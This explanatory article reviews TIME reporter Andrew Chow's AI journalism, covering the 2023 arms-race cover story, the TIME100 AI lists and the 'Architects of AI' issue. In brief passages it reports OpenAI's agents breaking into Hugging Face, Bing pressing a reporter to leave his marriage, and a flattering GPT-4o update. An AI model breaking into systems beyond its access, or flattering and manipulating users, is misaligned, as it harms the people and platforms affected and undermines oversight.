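# Andrew R. Chow's TIME reporting on the AI race and AI leaders

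## Who Andrew Chow is and what he has written about AI

Andrew R. Chow is a technology correspondent at TIME. His TIME author page, *Andrew R. Chow*, lists his beat as crypto, AI, tech regulation and culture. He works from Washington, according to a staff memo that TIME (2026) published on August 31. He has covered AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he co-wrote the February 2023 story that first put AI on TIME's cover. That story was about companies racing one another to release products, while most of what he published in the first half of 2026 is about the people and towns living with the results.

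A few terms recur in his work. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. Chow used the term more loosely, to mean an AI as smart as a human, in a September 2024 TIME profile of Rohit Prasad, who was leading Amazon's attempt to build it. A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest new ones train and run AI models and use as much power as a city. In 2023, Chow used "AI arms race" to mean the contest between technology companies to release AI products first, though other writers often use the phrase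 for rivalry between states.

### Crypto, culture and a book on FTX

Chow has also written for The New York Times, the music magazine Pitchfork and NBC News, according to *Andrew R Chow*, a biography from his publisher, Simon & Schuster. By the time of that biography, he had written four TIME cover stories, including the 2023 story on the AI arms race and a profile of Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain. The Buterin profile ran some months before the crypto crash of 2022.

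That crash is the subject of his first book, *Cryptomania: Hype, Hope, and the Fall of FTX's Billion-Dollar Fintech Empire*, which Simon & Schuster published on August 6, 2024. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. Chow blames the crash largely on the risky financial products that Bankman-Fried built. The Publishers Weekly reviewer, in *Cryptomania* (2024), thought Chow was at his best when he wrote about Bankman-Fried alongside people who had believed in the technology. One of them is Owo Anietie, a Nigerian artist who hoped to lift his family out of poverty by selling NFTs (digital tokens that record ownership of an image or other file). After FTX's bankruptcy, the NFT market was worth almost nothing. A reviewer at the crypto news site Blockworks wrote in *‘Cryptomania’ reveals the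 true cost of SBF’s charitable facade* that, of the five books on Bankman-Fried, only Chow's closely examined the damage to the people Bankman-Fried had claimed to help.

Chow takes much the same approach in his AI reporting, again looking for people outside company leadership who are harmed by a boom and following an industry's efforts to win over Washington. The book excerpt that TIME ran in August 2024 described Bankman-Fried's influence campaign there. That October, Chow wrote about crypto money in the 2024 elections. In December, he explained what the tech industry could expect from David Sacks, the investor Donald Trump had chosen to oversee AI and crypto policy. In September 2025, he reported on what Anthropic wanted from the government.

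Chow's culture beat overlaps with his AI reporting in several stories about music, including ones on machine-made songs that crowd out human ones on streaming services and scammers who use AI to impersonate a rock band and cheat its fans.

### His AI articles from 2023 to 2026

The table gives a selection, chosen to show the range of subjects and forms.

| Date | Work | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Cover story on the AI arms race between companies | Chow and Billy Perrigo |
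| September 5, 2024 | Fourteen short profiles for TIME100 AI, the magazine's annual list of influential people in AI | Chow |
| September 17, 2024 | "Elon Musk's AI Data Center Sparks Backlash," on a historically Black community in Memphis | Chow |
| October 2, 2024 | "Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds" | Chow |
| October 30, 2024 | "AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections" | Chow |
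| August 26–27, 2025 | At least eleven profiles for the next TIME100 AI | Chow |
| September 16, 2025 | "What Anthropic Wants From Washington" | Chow |
| October 2, 2025 | "Why AI Companies Are Pivoting to Video" | Perrigo and Chow |
| December 11, 2025 | Person of the Year, "The Architects of AI" | Several writers, Chow among them |
| February 19, 2026 | Cover story, "The People vs. AI" | Chow |
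| March 4, 2026 | "A New Lawsuit Blames Google Gemini For Man's Suicide" | Chow |
| June 25, 2026 | Investigation of worker safety at Stargate, OpenAI's data center project | Chow |

Chow's work for TIME has shifted almost entirely to AI. Between mid-September 2024 and early January 2025, TIME published twenty articles under his name, nine of them about AI, judging by their titles and summaries. The rest covered crypto, music, film and business figures. On August 2, 2026, his page listed fifteen articles from February to June of that year, fourteen about AI and one about Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show.

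About five of the fifteen articles concern data centers. Two come from Abilene, Texas, the site of the first Stargate data center. One covers a housing shortage that followed the construction boom, and the other covers injuries among the workers. A third describes how Henrico County, Virginia, used data center revenue to fund housing, and is the only one of the five mainly about a benefit to a host community. The others are "The People vs. AI" and a June report on activists who use elections to fight data centers. Chow also writes about AI in hospitals, layoffs at Oracle, Muslim worship and Pope Leo XIV's teaching on AI.

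Judging by their titles, none of the fifteen articles is mainly about competition between labs. Titles are a rough guide, since an article about a building site can also discuss the rush to finish it, and five months is a short sample. TIME also divides the beat among its reporters, which explains some of the pattern. Harry Booth, a colleague on the AI team, co-wrote the March 2026 cover story on Anthropic's rise and its standoff with the Trump administration, and Perrigo has written most often about the race itself. The count therefore doesn't show that Chow had stopped thinking the race important.

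Chow's page lists no articles after June 25, 2026. Other reporters covered related stories that summer. TIME's *AI* page for late July includes Simmone Shah's article on the growing community backlash to data centers, which Chow had covered a month earlier. Booth wrote about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Perrigo wrote about the fight over open-source AI. Chow was still at the magazine on August 31, when the memo from editor in chief Sam Jacobs and executive editor Alex Altman named him and Perrigo as the two established correspondents on the AI beat.

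Judging by the same memo, Chow will probably write less about the labs in future. Jacobs and Altman put Booth in charge of covering them from San Francisco, where he moves in January 2027. They also hired Naomi Nix from The Washington Post to report from Washington on policy, regulation and the industry's political influence, subjects close to those Chow covers. They announced no change to Chow's beat.

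### Who wrote what

Readers easily confuse Chow's work with that of Billy Perrigo, TIME's London-based AI correspondent, because the two have shared bylines on some of the magazine's most prominent AI stories. They wrote the February 2023 cover story together, as Jacobs (2023) noted in *From the Editor* when he quoted it that September. But Perrigo, not Chow, led the January 2023 investigation into the Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour labeling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Perrigo is also the listed author of "The AI Tipping Point," the magazine's September 2026 cover story.

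In TIME's September 8, 2025 issue, Perrigo wrote the feature on the race between American and Chinese firms to reach AGI, and Justin Worland, another staff writer, wrote the one on data centers and electricity prices in Georgia (TIME, 2025). Chow wrote profiles for the TIME100 AI. His run of data center stories in 2026 therefore added to coverage by his colleagues as well as his own, though he had been early to the subject with his Memphis report a year before.

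Attributing items in *In the Loop*, TIME's AI newsletter, takes more care. When Jacobs introduced it in that 2025 issue, he named Perrigo and Chow as its authors, but TIME credits the September 26, 2025 issue, on the United Nations' warnings about AI, to Chow alone. In August 2026, Jacobs and Altman promised to relaunch the newsletter within weeks and later publish it daily, and said that Nix and another new correspondent, Manisha Ganguly, would contribute. From then on, readers can infer little about who wrote an item from the newsletter's name alone.

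TIME's Person of the Year article, *The Architects of AI*, was also written by a group. TIME's page data list only Charlie Campbell, who covers Asia for the magazine, so the short citation is Campbell (2025). Chow has said that he was one of the writers and that the phrase about AI billionaires who "grabbed the wheel of history" was his. The rest of the text is the group's work, and the magazine chose whom to honor.

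TIME also has commercial partnerships with companies its reporters cover. In his 2025 letter, Jacobs told readers about deals with OpenAI and the data company Scale AI, and he credited the OpenAI deal with helping to make TIME one of the most cited sources on ChatGPT. Nothing suggests that either deal shaped Chow's articles, several of which are unwelcome to OpenAI.

### Telling his reporting from his views

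A claim in one of Chow's articles may be his own finding, someone else's finding that he reports, or his opinion. In his October 2024 article on risk management, the verdict "very weak" is the conclusion of a study he was reporting on. The article therefore doesn't prove that Chow himself considers the labs reckless. Similarly, in his March 2026 story on the Gemini lawsuit, the account of what the chatbot told the dead man comes from the family's legal filings.

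Chow's June 2026 Stargate investigation is original reporting based on government reports, court documents, emergency calls and interviews with workers. Another reporter could retrace much of the evidence. Articles of this kind are the strongest factual sources among his writing on AI.

Cover stories mix reporting with argument. When Chow and Perrigo called the arrival of generative AI "the most important technological breakthrough since social media," they were giving their own judgment and cited no expert or measurement. "The People vs. AI" argues that anxiety about AI unites Americans who agree on little else. Jacobs wrote in TIME that Chow had set out to listen to the people who make up that opposition, so the story is good evidence of what opponents fear and why. It is weaker evidence than the surveys of how common their views are.

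Headlines also deserve some caution, since editors write them at most magazines. But the headline about AI's "underwhelming" effect on the 2024 elections is worth remembering, because Chow found in the article that a widely predicted harm had largely not occurred.

Interviews are the best source for Chow's views in his own words. In *The People vs. AI* (Lost Debate, February 2026), he talks with the podcaster Ravi Gupta for most of an hour about the opposition to AI. The episode's description includes the idea that this is a defining political fight of the decade, which is Gupta's.

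The transcript of *Time's 'Person' of the Year*, a December 2025 WNYC call-in program hosted by Brian Lehrer, records Chow's views more fully. He was blunter there than in most of his articles. He said that in 2025 most of the labs had "cast AI safety to the wayside" to get products out faster. He made an exception for Anthropic, which he said was focused on safety, "or at least that's what their messaging is." When a medical student called in to ask how anyone could trust leaders who promise safeguards, Chow agreed that the doubt was justified and pointed to outside testing by public bodies. He thought the Trump administration had neglected such testing and the European Union was perhaps taking it more seriously.

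Chow called early research on AI's effect on jobs inconclusive and cited a Stanford study that found young workers in fields exposed to AI were struggling to get hired. He had no doubt, though, that many chief executives intend to replace workers once AI is good enough. He thought it undeniable that AI companies train their models on copyrighted works, but left it to the courts to decide whether that is fair use. He also discussed a hopeful case, a therapy chatbot called Therabot, whose designer argues that tools built by mental health professionals could ease a shortage of care.

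In the live radio interview, Chow counted passing the bar exam among AI's achievements of 2025, but OpenAI had reported that result for GPT-4 in March 2023. The interview is strong evidence of what he believes about the industry, but his articles are a safer source for dates and figures.

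## The 2023 argument that competition puts speed before safety

*The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (Chow and Perrigo, 2023) argued that technology companies were rushing generative AI to market before they knew how to make it safe. In an accompanying email to readers, Chow and Perrigo explained that TIME's editor in chief, Edward Felsenthal, had assigned the story only a week earlier, but that they had already spent months interviewing people at every level of the industry, from data labelers in Kenya to chief executives. Each also had a precedent in mind from earlier reporting, crypto for Chow and social media for Perrigo. They asked whether the excitement about AI was another cycle of fast money that would soon disappear, and decided that this time was different. They advised readers to be "concerned at least as much as you're excited."

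### What "arms race" means

The cover story describes a race between companies. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also called it a race, saying "A race starts today" when he unveiled a version of the Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on February 7, 2023.

In March 2023 NBC News reported growing fears of a different AI arms race, between the United States and China, according to Carnegie Council's *ChatGPT has thrown gasoline on fears of a U.S.-China arms race* (2023). The defense analyst Paul Scharre rejects that description. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called the contest an "adoption competition," since AI takes up only about 1% of the US Defense Department's budget. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that talk of an arms race with China helps technology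 companies win government favors and keeps military AI from proper safety scrutiny.

How to slow a race between AI labs depends on whether each lab would slow down if the others did. Suppose there are two labs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. In an assurance game, each would rather slow down if it could trust the other to do the same, and races only for fear of being left behind. A prisoner's dilemma calls for penalties that change the payoffs, while reliable information about what rivals are doing may be enough in an assurance game. Chow and Perrigo didn't say which they had in mind, and their account fits either.

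### How the race began

Their story begins with AI labs keeping their most capable image and text generators largely to themselves for several years while they studied the dangers. In August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. In September OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its own image generator, Dall-E 2, and at the end of November it opened ChatGPT to the public. Google declared a "code red" and rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI.

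The chronology is mostly sound, but the story might make Microsoft's commitment to OpenAI seem newer than it was. Microsoft had already invested more than $3 billion in the company since 2019, according to The Week's *2023*. Chow and Perrigo were slightly early in writing that Google had rushed Bard to market. In February 2023, only selected testers could use it, and Google opened it to the public on March 21.

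The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that each release prompted the next. OpenAI said it dropped the Dall-E 2 waiting list because its safety filters had improved, and it might have done so without Stability AI's example. The evidence is stronger for Google. Fortune (2023) reported on February 1 that Google had been more cautious than its rivals about public access. By then, according to an internal memo, it had told one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT."

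### Whether rivalry shortened caution

Google announced Bard five days after the Fortune report, and Microsoft announced the new Bing the day after that. Both launches went badly, BuzzFeed News reported. Users spotted a factual error in Google's promotional video, and its parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. Microsoft had to restrict Bing after it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, told BuzzFeed News that ever faster launches could undo earlier progress on responsible release. Google later admitted that it hadn't thought Bard was ready for the public, according to The Week.

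These failures were more embarrassing than dangerous, and the companies didn't give up caution altogether. Rivalry clearly hurried some products, but not every release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its next major model, in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, after months of testing and safety work during the most frantic part of the race.

Chow and Perrigo also reported the main argument against holding back, which is that public release gives society time to prepare. OpenAI has defended this view for years. People learn what AI can do from early, weak systems, and they find faults while these are still easy to fix. Bing's outbursts are a fair example, since a reporter could find the problem and Microsoft could correct it before anyone depended on the product.

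But the argument leaves out the competition and spending that the launch of ChatGPT set off. These brought stronger systems sooner, which used up some of the time the launch was meant to provide. It is also doubtful that governments and companies used the rest well. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the world still lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress."

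### The number of alignment researchers

To show that safety research was lagging, Chow and Perrigo cited an estimate from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, that 80 to 120 people worldwide worked full-time on alignment, while thousands of engineers were making AI more capable. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a September 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy.

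By the forum post author's own definition, the number of researchers doubled in three years, so the sixfold gap between Conjecture's figure and the post's overstates the field's growth. The same author had estimated about 300 technical researchers in 2022, roughly three times Conjecture's figure for nearly the same date. The two estimates probably counted different things, since the forum post includes people who test models for dangerous abilities or study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and Conjecture may not have counted all of that work as alignment.

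Even the figure of 600 is rough. The author used an AI research tool to find organizations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. One organization, Apart Research, appears in the list twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. The author also agreed with a university researcher who commented that the method counts employees of AI safety organizations and so misses academics who do the same work under another name. This omission is a bigger problem, and it means the true total is probably higher.

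A headcount also separates safety work from capability work, though the two often overlap. Alignment researchers, for example, did much to develop the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made ChatGPT useful. Still, Chow and Perrigo were probably right that safety research was falling behind. According to the forum post, the number of technical safety staff grows 21% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little under four years. The largest technology companies, by contrast, more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, mainly to build data centers for AI.

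### The comparison with social media

Chow and Perrigo feared that AI companies would repeat what they saw as social media's worst mistake, putting growth before safety. But three weeks earlier Shontell (2023), Fortune's editor in chief, thought big technology companies were being slow with AI partly because they didn't want to repeat social media's mistakes or make worse ones. That described Google reasonably well in January but was out of date by the second week of February.

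The comparison is imperfect because social media companies discovered many of their products' harms after they had enormous audiences, while AI labs published research on misinformation and other likely harms before they released much at all. But companies can still have a commercial reason to risk a harm they know about. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company explained that it had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because people in trials liked it. This is close to the choice Chow and Perrigo warned about, although OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

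### Companies as powerful as states

Chow and Perrigo expected the winners of the race to control systems that the whole economy depends on, which would give them enough power to rival states. Khlaaf has made a similar argument about companies that push AI into every kind of product.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI business, called for slower development. President Trump dismissed the idea, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* (2026), so three of the most powerful companies in AI failed to persuade the US government. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries can "self-regulate," which would leave companies to write rules that the state normally writes.

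The prediction also assumed that a few companies would win. More than three years later, several leading labs are still competing, and each limits what the others can charge or demand. This creates a tension in the 2023 argument, because more rivals make power less concentrated but give each company more reason to hurry.

### Self-improving AI and the survey of researchers

The gravest warning in the cover story is that AI able to improve itself without human guidance could wipe out humanity. In support, Chow and Perrigo cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of AI researchers put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% or more.

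The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)," was 5%. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

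"Nearly half" is therefore accurate, but it describes only the more worried respondents, and opinions varied widely. AI Impacts asked about self-improvement in a separate question, which presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. A third of respondents thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct, 46% thought it was unlikely to be, and 21% gave it about an even chance.

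AI Impacts ran a larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, but the share who put it at 10% or more fell to 38%, a result cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The fall is hard to interpret because AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six.

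Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" point of view. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Her best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or similar disempowerment. Worried researchers therefore probably didn't skew the result by replying in greater numbers. But this doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, because a question that mentions extinction might easily sway someone who has never considered it.

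Researchers at University College London avoided that problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. They concluded that existential threat was not a leading concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Grace puts the response rate at only 4%. In any case, the findings are compatible, because a person can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation.

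*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned.

AI self-improvement has become a practical matter since 2023. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

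The main objection is that an AI can help with research without being able to run it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do much of the devising, testing and making of successive improvements, with limited human direction. That need not mean one AI rewriting its own code. The paper treats the possibility as uncertain because AI still had trouble with long, complex tasks, but this evidence dates quickly. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) counts AI's ability to work coherently for long periods among the reasons that self-improvement now seems plausible. He also argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. Chow and Perrigo were right to take the possibility seriously in 2023, but the survey they cited is little evidence of how likely it is.

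### Three forecasts

Chow and Perrigo also made more ordinary predictions that are easier to check. They expected advertising to reach chatbot answers, and it did. Microsoft began testing ads in Bing's chatbot in March 2023, a month after the story appeared. OpenAI began a US test in February 2026 for ChatGPT users on its free and cheapest plans. It labels the ads, places them below the answers and says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. Advertisers have bought space beside the answers, which is a milder outcome than paying to change them.

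They also expected publishers to lose readers as chatbots answered questions directly. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches with an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. The gap is large, but searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so it doesn't measure exactly how much traffic publishers lose to the summaries. In September 2025, the owner of Rolling Stone sued Google over such losses.

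The third forecast, of a financial bubble, remains unsettled. Chow and Perrigo wrote that the technology was real but that a bubble was growing quickly around it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was worth more than $500 billion in February 2023 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. An investor who sold because of the warning would have missed most of that rise. In November 2026 the news site Digital Journal reported a "bloodbath" for tech firms as the US midterm elections fed fears about AI. A sharp fall is consistent with a bubble, but so far it doesn't show that most of the money was badly spent.

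### When the rivals asked to slow down

Leaders of competing AI companies have said they want to slow down, which is odd if competition keeps companies from holding back. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down and agree on safety standards, and said he would bring in outside monitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly agreed, The Week reported.

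If these leaders mean what they say, they are in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if the others did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same, because it can ask everyone to slow down while it continues to race. Companies' actions are better evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused parts of its work on new frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A leading lab could evidently hold back on its own, at least partly and after a serious incident. In an earlier example from the cover story, labs kept their models private for years before Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT.

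The claim that rivals can't hold back is therefore too strong. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* claimed more carefully that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." This claim is consistent with OpenAI's pause and explains why Amodei appealed to the whole industry. Chow and Perrigo's argument is convincing in this weaker form.

But the US government refused to help. Trump called the warnings "a hoax." Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quoted his explanation that "whoever wins AI, wins." Axios quoted the Treasury's view that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." The public was more sympathetic to a slowdown. In the five national polls Hendrix compared, 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

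An agreement among American labs would not meet the administration's objection unless China's labs slowed down too. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. In 2023 Chow and Perrigo described companies pushing one another to go faster. By September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, and rivalry between states had become a major obstacle.

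## How his work and TIME's lists portray AI leaders

TIME chooses people for its lists by their influence on the world, for better or worse. It picked Adolf Hitler as Person of the Year for 1938 and Joseph Stalin twice. Jacobs applied the same idea to AI in 2023, when he introduced the first TIME100 AI. He wrote that people are behind every advance in machine learning, from the hidden workers who make chatbots safer to the individuals who decide how to use the technology.

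By this standard, being on the list doesn't mean that someone has done good. But TIME doesn't always write about its choices so neutrally. In its 2025 Person of the Year announcement, quoted in Mediaite's *Time Magazine Skewered Over ‘Person of the Year’ Reveal*, TIME honored AI's builders for "wowing and worrying humanity," which is fairly neutral, but also for "transcending the possible," which is praise. Jacobs (2026), in *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, presented the newest honorees as additions to "our community of AI leaders."

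### Who gets on the TIME100 AI

TIME's editors choose who appears on the lists. Ayesha Javed, who oversaw the 2025 list, was also lead editor in 2026. The credits list Chow as one of the reporters, so he probably had little say in the final choice. The editors sort people into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers, and they favor newcomers. Only 16 people on the 2025 list had appeared before, according to TIME.

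The lists also include critics of the industry. In 2023 TIME listed Altman with the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, both prominent critics, and Sneha Revanur, an 18-year-old campaigner. The 2025 list included Pope Leo XIV and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about its dangers. This supports the claim that TIME is measuring influence, since an industry award would be unlikely to go to so many of the industry's critics.

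The categories are less even-handed. TIME includes critics in its lists but mostly reserves the "Leaders" category for executives. In TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2026), all 23 entries under "Leaders" went to people who run or help run companies, and the pope was in another category. In *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), the only exception among the 23 "Leaders" entries was Arvind Raman, a US government official responsible for testing AI.

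The label "innovator" is also doubtful. Gizmodo objected when TIME gave it to Rootport, a Japanese manga author who had used the image generator Midjourney to illustrate a book in six weeks and admitted he couldn't draw. He may have influenced the debate over AI art without inventing anything.

The preference for newcomers might be one reason the 2024 list left out Musk, whom Chow had profiled the year before. It can't be the only one, because the editors kept Altman, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had all been on the first list. The New York Post (2024) called Musk "conspicuously absent" and noted that TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs a company that had invested in rival labs. But Musk returned to the list in 2025 and 2026, which makes a lasting grudge unlikely.

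### The profiles Chow wrote

TIME has published at least 43 TIME100 AI profiles under Chow's byline. The table gives 27 of them.

| Year | Technology companies and investors | Arts and entertainment | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Reid Hoffman, Mustafa Suleyman, Aidan Gomez, Kevin Scott, Noam Shazeer, Richard Socher | Charlie Brooker, Lilly Wachowski, Holly Herndon, Grimes, Stephanie Dinkins, Sougwen Chung, Linda Dounia Rebeiz | Alondra Nelson |
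| 2024 | Rohit Prasad, Mira Murati | Willonius Hatcher | Lina Khan |
| 2025 | Fei-Fei Li | Natasha Lyonne, Rick Rubin | Sam Rodriques, Ana Helena Ulbrich |
| 2026 | Daniel Nadler | | A.G. Sulzberger |

Chow wrote about several powerful investors and executives in 2023, but his subjects in 2024 and 2025 were more often artists, researchers and officials. Perrigo and Booth wrote the entries on Altman, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in those years. Chow's colleagues' profiles and the Person of the Year article he helped write show more about how TIME portrays the heads of the biggest AI companies than his own entries do.

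His 2023 profile of the Canadian pop musician Grimes (Claire Boucher) begins with her 2018 lyric that AI will reward its admirers when it reigns. Some fans had assumed she was joking, but Chow wrote that she had "only doubled down in her devotion to potential future AI overlords." The tone is wry, but he takes her work seriously and credits her with Elf.Tech, software that lets other people sing in her voice. She encouraged musicians to release the results if they shared the royalties with her. Her consent distinguishes this arrangement from the rock band scam that Chow covered in June 2026.

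Chow's profile of Sougwen Chung is more plainly admiring. Chung trained an AI system on decades of their own abstract paintings, then built robots that paint beside the artist on large canvases. The robots copy a line as Chung paints it and extend it with new patterns. Chow contrasts this with most AI artists, who stay at their computers. Sougwen Chung (2024) posted what appears to be the profile's text on their own website as news of the honor.

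Later events can also make a profile look worse. Chow wrote the 2023 entry on Noam Shazeer, who was then chief executive of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented characters. Campbell, Chow and Perrigo reported in the Person of the Year article that by December 2025 several families had sued the company over the deaths of teenagers. Character.AI responded that it had added safety measures, including limits on teenagers' use.

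### "The Architects of AI"

Campbell, Chow and Perrigo share the byline of the Person of the Year article, and five colleagues contributed reporting. The article doesn't show who wrote which passage.

The article opens with Huang looking exhausted in a studio. He seems to come alive when someone plays Aerosmith and he puts on his black leather jacket. In a 75-minute interview, he told TIME that "every nation needs to build" AI and that it would raise the world's annual output from $100 trillion to $500 trillion. The writers describe him as visionary and quick-tempered, and report that he had become close to President Trump, who called him late at night.

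Campbell and his co-authors credit Altman with setting the industry's pace. They also report that OpenAI expected to run a $9 billion deficit in 2025, and that Altman announced erotica for ChatGPT a few months after saying he was proud that the company had not offered a sexbot avatar. They write that Musk built data centers in record time, and that his chatbot Grok let users talk with a pornographic avatar even in "kids mode." They portray Zuckerberg as raiding rivals' staff and paying some engineers more than professional athletes earn. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, predicted that machines would be 10,000 times as smart as people within a decade.

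The central claim is that in 2025 the debate about using AI responsibly "gave way to a sprint to deploy it as fast as possible." There is good evidence that this was true of the companies and the White House. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend a combined $370 billion that year on data centers and other AI infrastructure. Trump revoked Biden's more cautious AI policies in his first week back in office, and his administration dropped investigations of technology companies.

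The article itself shows that the debate continued elsewhere. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban minors from using chatbots, and John McAuliff won a seat in Virginia's legislature after campaigning against unchecked data center growth. It also reported that warnings of human extinction had "mostly quieted." That was out of date within a year, after the heads of three leading AI companies called for slower development.

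The most serious harm described in the article is the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT for months before he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, which blamed his "misuse" of the product. The article also covers cheating at school, fake videos, and job cuts, including 14,000 corporate layoffs at Amazon.

One of its claims goes further than the OpenAI estimate behind it. OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The writers concluded that some half a million people were "regularly exhibiting mania or psychosis" on the platform. But the estimate covers possible signs in a single week, so it doesn't establish that these people have either condition or show the signs regularly. It also doesn't measure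 how many would have been ill without ChatGPT.

### Amodei and Huang on selling chips to China

The "architects" of the title disagreed on important matters. According to TIME's summary of the story, Chow reported in September 2025 on a Washington event where Amodei and other Anthropic leaders pushed for safety guardrails and export controls. These export controls limit sales abroad, especially to China, of the advanced chips used to train and run AI.

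Both policies could help Anthropic as well as the public. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and new safety rules cost less for a company that already follows similar ones. Amodei may sincerely believe in both policies, but readers should know that he also had a business reason to ask for them.

Huang had the opposite interest, because Nvidia sells the chips. Campbell, Chow and Perrigo reported that he feared a Chinese rival would develop in Nvidia's absence. Huang had more influence than Amodei on this issue. White House officials thought it better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On December 8, three days before the article appeared, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

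### Do the profiles flatter?

Critics of the Person of the Year issue mostly attacked its cover. One of the two covers is a painting that recreates a famous 1932 photograph of ironworkers eating lunch on a beam high above Manhattan, with Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg, Huang and others in the workers' places. Hyperallergic's *TIME’s “Person of the Year” Swaps Construction Workers for Tech Billionaires* called them "tech oligarchs" and described them as looking self-important. Chow didn't make the painting, and six months later he published his investigation into injuries among the people building Stargate.

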